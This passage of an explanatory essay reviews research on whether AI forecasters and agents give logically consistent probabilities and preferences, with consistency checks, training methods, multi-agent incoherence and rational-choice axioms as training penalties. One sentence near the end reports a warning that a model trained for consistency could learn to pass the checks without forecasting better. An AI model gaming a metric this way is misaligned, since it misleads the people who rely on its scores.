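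A trader moves both prices from 60% to 50%. The trader loses 0.182 in the winning party's market, from ln(0.5/0.6), and gains 0.223 in the losing party's market, from ln(0.5/0.4). The profit is 0.041 whichever party wins. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would guarantee a profit of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check.

By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the opposite-event check in 58% of cases based on prediction-market questions. It failed in 56% of cases when the second question only reworded the first.

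More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. The table gives the correlation between the Brier score and the average violation, which is positive if more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

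| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P × chance of Q given P = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite total 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of "P or Q" fits the chances of P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Stronger models may be both more consistent and better at forecasting. Scores on a general-knowledge test also predicted forecasting accuracy, though somewhat less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers tested only a few models. The large differences between checks suggest that consistency doesn't improve on every check at once.

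Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent by replacing them with the prices that a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would have moved them to. The new forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to correct them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. A forecaster could pass several of the checks without providing any information by answering 50% to every question.

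### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

However, training for accuracy can improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used RL to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions generated from news reports. The reward depended on whether the model's answer was correct and how well its stated probability matched the outcome. The model's long-term predictions also became more consistent, even though the reward didn't compare forecasts with one another.

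This is the clearest case so far in which selecting models for a score also made them more consistent, even though the score didn't measure consistency. Forecasts close to the true probabilities must be nearly consistent with one another, because the true probabilities are fully consistent. For example, if a model's forecasts are all within 5 percentage points of the true probabilities, its forecasts for an event and its opposite must total between 90% and 110%.

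Unlike forecasts, preferences can't be checked against outcomes, so they have no external standard unless somebody supplies one, as the company would by grading both roles at 15 credits per hour. Success on forecasts is therefore only limited evidence that greater capability will make preferences consistent.

Even recent AI forecasters contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. They asked it groups of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. The table compares this method with other ways of correcting the original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

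| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. When two forecasts conflict, either could be wrong, and consistency alone doesn't determine which to change. The reasoning helps with that decision. When Yuan and colleagues withheld it from their trained model, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

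### When each part is consistent and the whole is not

The forecasting problem closest to the company's is in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), which studies agents that divide a question among several models. In one example, four specialist models each estimate the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 will come from a different sector. The sectors cover every possibility, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they total 250% because no specialist sees the others' questions.

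Kotawala proves that consistency within every component guarantees consistency of the whole only if no constraint links the components. To measure a failure, he takes the distance from the combined forecasts to the nearest consistent set. For m outcomes that should total 100%, this is usually

|total − 1| / √m.

In the example, it is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

On 67 sets of prediction-market questions, the average distance from consistency was 0.118 for a group of mid-range models and 0.072 for a stronger group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With four outcomes, these distances correspond to probabilities that total about 24 and 14 percentage points away from 100%. Although the stronger group's errors were smaller, 97.8% of its combined forecasts were inconsistent, compared with 94% for the mid-range group. In a smaller test where copies of one model filled every role, about half the inconsistency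 remained.

More capable systems did much better when one component could see the whole problem. A leading reasoning model that could consult the specialists before submitting an answer produced no inconsistent forecasts in 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven times as many calls to them as collecting one forecast from each. Most of Kotawala's experiments assigned questions to models at random, so they don't show how often deployed agents have this problem. But they suggest that the structure of a system can matter as much as the ability of its models. The company's coding agent and adviser have no component that sees both roles, so making each smarter might leave their exchange rates as far apart as before.

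### Using the axioms as a training signal

Developers could also train for consistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes testing models against the axioms of rational choice and penalizing violations during training. The method needs no human ratings or correct answers, because a program generates the choice problems and calculates how badly the model's responses conflict.

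Andrews uses theorems similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but with conditions that a program can check from a limited number of answers. For probabilities, he uses de Finetti's theorem and sets the penalty to the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. For purchases, he uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat.

An invented example shows how Afriat's test works. A shopper has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea. On Monday a coffee costs $2 and a tea $1, and the shopper buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the choices imply a preference for the first basket on Monday and for the second on Tuesday. No utility function that values having more of each drink fits both choices. The contradiction disappears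 only if the test reduces each budget by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

Another penalty covers beliefs and preferences together, using portfolios whose payouts depend on what happens. It is zero only if one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the model's choices. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

Tests of spending choices suggest that consistency in a single domain may not require much capability. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on the budget measure in each of four areas, higher than people scored in similar experiments. However, the study offered only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. In other work he cites, models told to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts,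 made substantially less consistent choices.

Passing such tests doesn't make a model good. Andrews warns that a fully coherent model has some set of beliefs and some utility function, but "both could be terrible." A model that always spends half its budget on coffee passes Afriat's test even if its user hates coffee. The penalties would therefore have to supplement other training signals. Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

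Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. With fixed roles, the penalty would encourage consistency within each batch but would not correct the company's mismatch. A developer could instead calculate the penalty across coding and advising together, with one budget and one stated set of priorities. Without those shared priorities, the penalty would count against a model for correctly serving two clients who value an engineer's hour differently.
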